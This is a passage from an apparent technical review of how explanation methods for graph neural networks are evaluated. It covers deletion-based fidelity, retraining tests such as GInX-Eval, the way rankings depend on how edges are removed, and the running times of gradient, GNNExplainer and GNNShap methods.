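A model trained on real molecules may respond arbitrarily to one with half its bonds missing. The prediction could then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted edges mattered. This out-of-distribution objection applies to both fidelity scores, but it is usually more serious for $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, because keeping only a small explanation deletes almost the whole graph.

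Comparing with random deletions, as pertinence does, answers part of the objection. If the explainer and the random order have each deleted ten edges, both graphs are damaged to a similar extent, and the unusual input alone should not favour either. But the damage is not always equal, because an explainer that isolates the target creates a more unusual input than one that deletes distant edges, and this may raise its score.

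Other evaluations change the intervention or the model. Shin and colleagues reduced the attention on an edge instead of deleting the edge. Silencing a message without changing the graph avoids implausible molecules, but Di Mauro and colleagues note that it can produce internal computations that did not occur in training. They describe two other methods, Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity, as randomising or fine-tuning the evaluation. Fine-tuning a model on graphs with missing edges should make those graphs less unlike its training data, but it also changes the model, so the test no longer strictly applies to the one being explained.

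GInX-Eval, which Amara and colleagues introduced in 2023, retrains the model on the graphs with edges deleted. If the retrained model is less accurate, the deleted edges held information that it could not recover from the rest of the graph. Amara and colleagues reported that many popular explainers, including gradient-based ones, did no better on this test than choosing edges at random.

This is the most unfavourable result for gradients, but retraining measures how well a new model can do without the deleted edges, not how much the original model relied on them. Suppose a model recognises houses by their triangular roofs, and a faithful explainer ranks the triangle's edges first. After those edges are deleted, a new model can learn to recognise the squares instead, and accuracy hardly falls. The explanation then scores poorly even though it described the original model correctly.

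Retraining can also hide the value of an explanation because the pattern of missing edges may reveal the label. An explainer chooses edges according to the predicted class, so a new model can learn this pattern and stay accurate. Both effects make good explanations look uninformative, so failing to beat random edges in a retraining test is weaker evidence against an explainer than failing to beat them on the original model.

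### Rankings do best under their own kind of removal

Even with the model fixed, the result of a deletion test depends on how the researcher defines deletion. Di Mauro and colleagues measured this dependence using their two versions of integrated gradients, one that scales each edge before normalisation and one that scales it after. They tested each version's ranking both by deleting the edges from the graph and by silencing their messages.

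They trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 models with two to five layers on nine graph-classification datasets, ten times each. They then removed up to half the edges in steps of 10% and added up the drop in the predicted class's logit. For GIN, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as their theorem requires. For GCN and GATv2, each ranking did better under the kind of removal it was built with in nine of the eleven remaining combinations of dataset and model.

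So an explainer can win a comparison because its designers and the evaluators happened to choose the same intervention. The choice of output matters too, but less. The result again held in nine combinations when the output was the class probability instead of the logit, and in eight when it was the margin over the other classes. It held in all eleven when the researchers treated the two directions of an edge as one unit.

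In the 2026 benchmark, Nerini and colleagues deleted edges from the graph, while the standard PyTorch Geometric versions of gradients and GNNExplainer mask messages after they are computed. Both methods faced this mismatch if the benchmark used those versions, so it probably does not explain the gap between their results.

Di Mauro and colleagues found a less regular pattern for GNNExplainer itself. A fixed ranking scored differently under the two kinds of removal in seven of the eleven combinations, but each version of the method did better under its own kind of removal in only four. One reason may be that restarts on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings. In a pilot, the rankings did not reliably settle at any training length up to 1,600 steps.

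The stability scores in the 2026 benchmark don't necessarily contradict this, because they depend on the distance between two normalised lists of mask values, not on how those values rank the edges. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 for edges in node classification, where 1 means identical explanations. But if one run gives two edges the values 0.5 and 0.6 and the next gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the stability is 0.91 although the ranking has reversed. A signed gradient has no starting values to vary, so repeated runs give the same ranking apart from rounding.

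### Running time

The first column below gives Nerini and colleagues' times for edge regression, in seconds per explanation. The other two give Akkas's total times for 100 target nodes. The studies used different hardware, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | One edge-regression target | 100 Cora nodes | 100 Reddit nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.32 | – | – |
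| GNNExplainer | 2.74 | 96 | 102 |
| GraphMask | 7.44 | – | – |
| PGExplainer | – | 0.40, plus 22.5 for training | 1.9, plus 492 for training |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | – | 6.7 | 178 |

GNNExplainer took about 90 times as long as a gradient in the first column and about 180 to 270 times as long in the others. Integrated gradients took about 44 times as long as the gradient for almost the same pertinence, so Nerini and colleagues recommend input times gradient as the default. PGExplainer is fast once trained, but training it is worthwhile only if a user wants many explanations of the same model. SubgraphX was slowest, and Akkas dropped it after it took more than 6,000 seconds for 15 small targets from Cora.

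GNNShap is fast mostly because it uses batching, which runs the model on many altered graphs at once. Without batching, the model runs for 100 Cora nodes took 519 seconds instead of 6.7. Batching also makes it practical to measure removal effects directly. At GNNShap's rate of 10,000 runs in 0.067 seconds, deleting each of a Cora target's 159 edges in turn would take about a millisecond plus overhead, while computing the gradient took 3.5 milliseconds per target. On Reddit, with 7,238 edges per target, the deletions would take a little over a second, more than 200 times as long as the gradient. For a shallow model and a small neighbourhood, there is little reason to estimate single-edge removal effects with a gradient when they can be measured this quickly.
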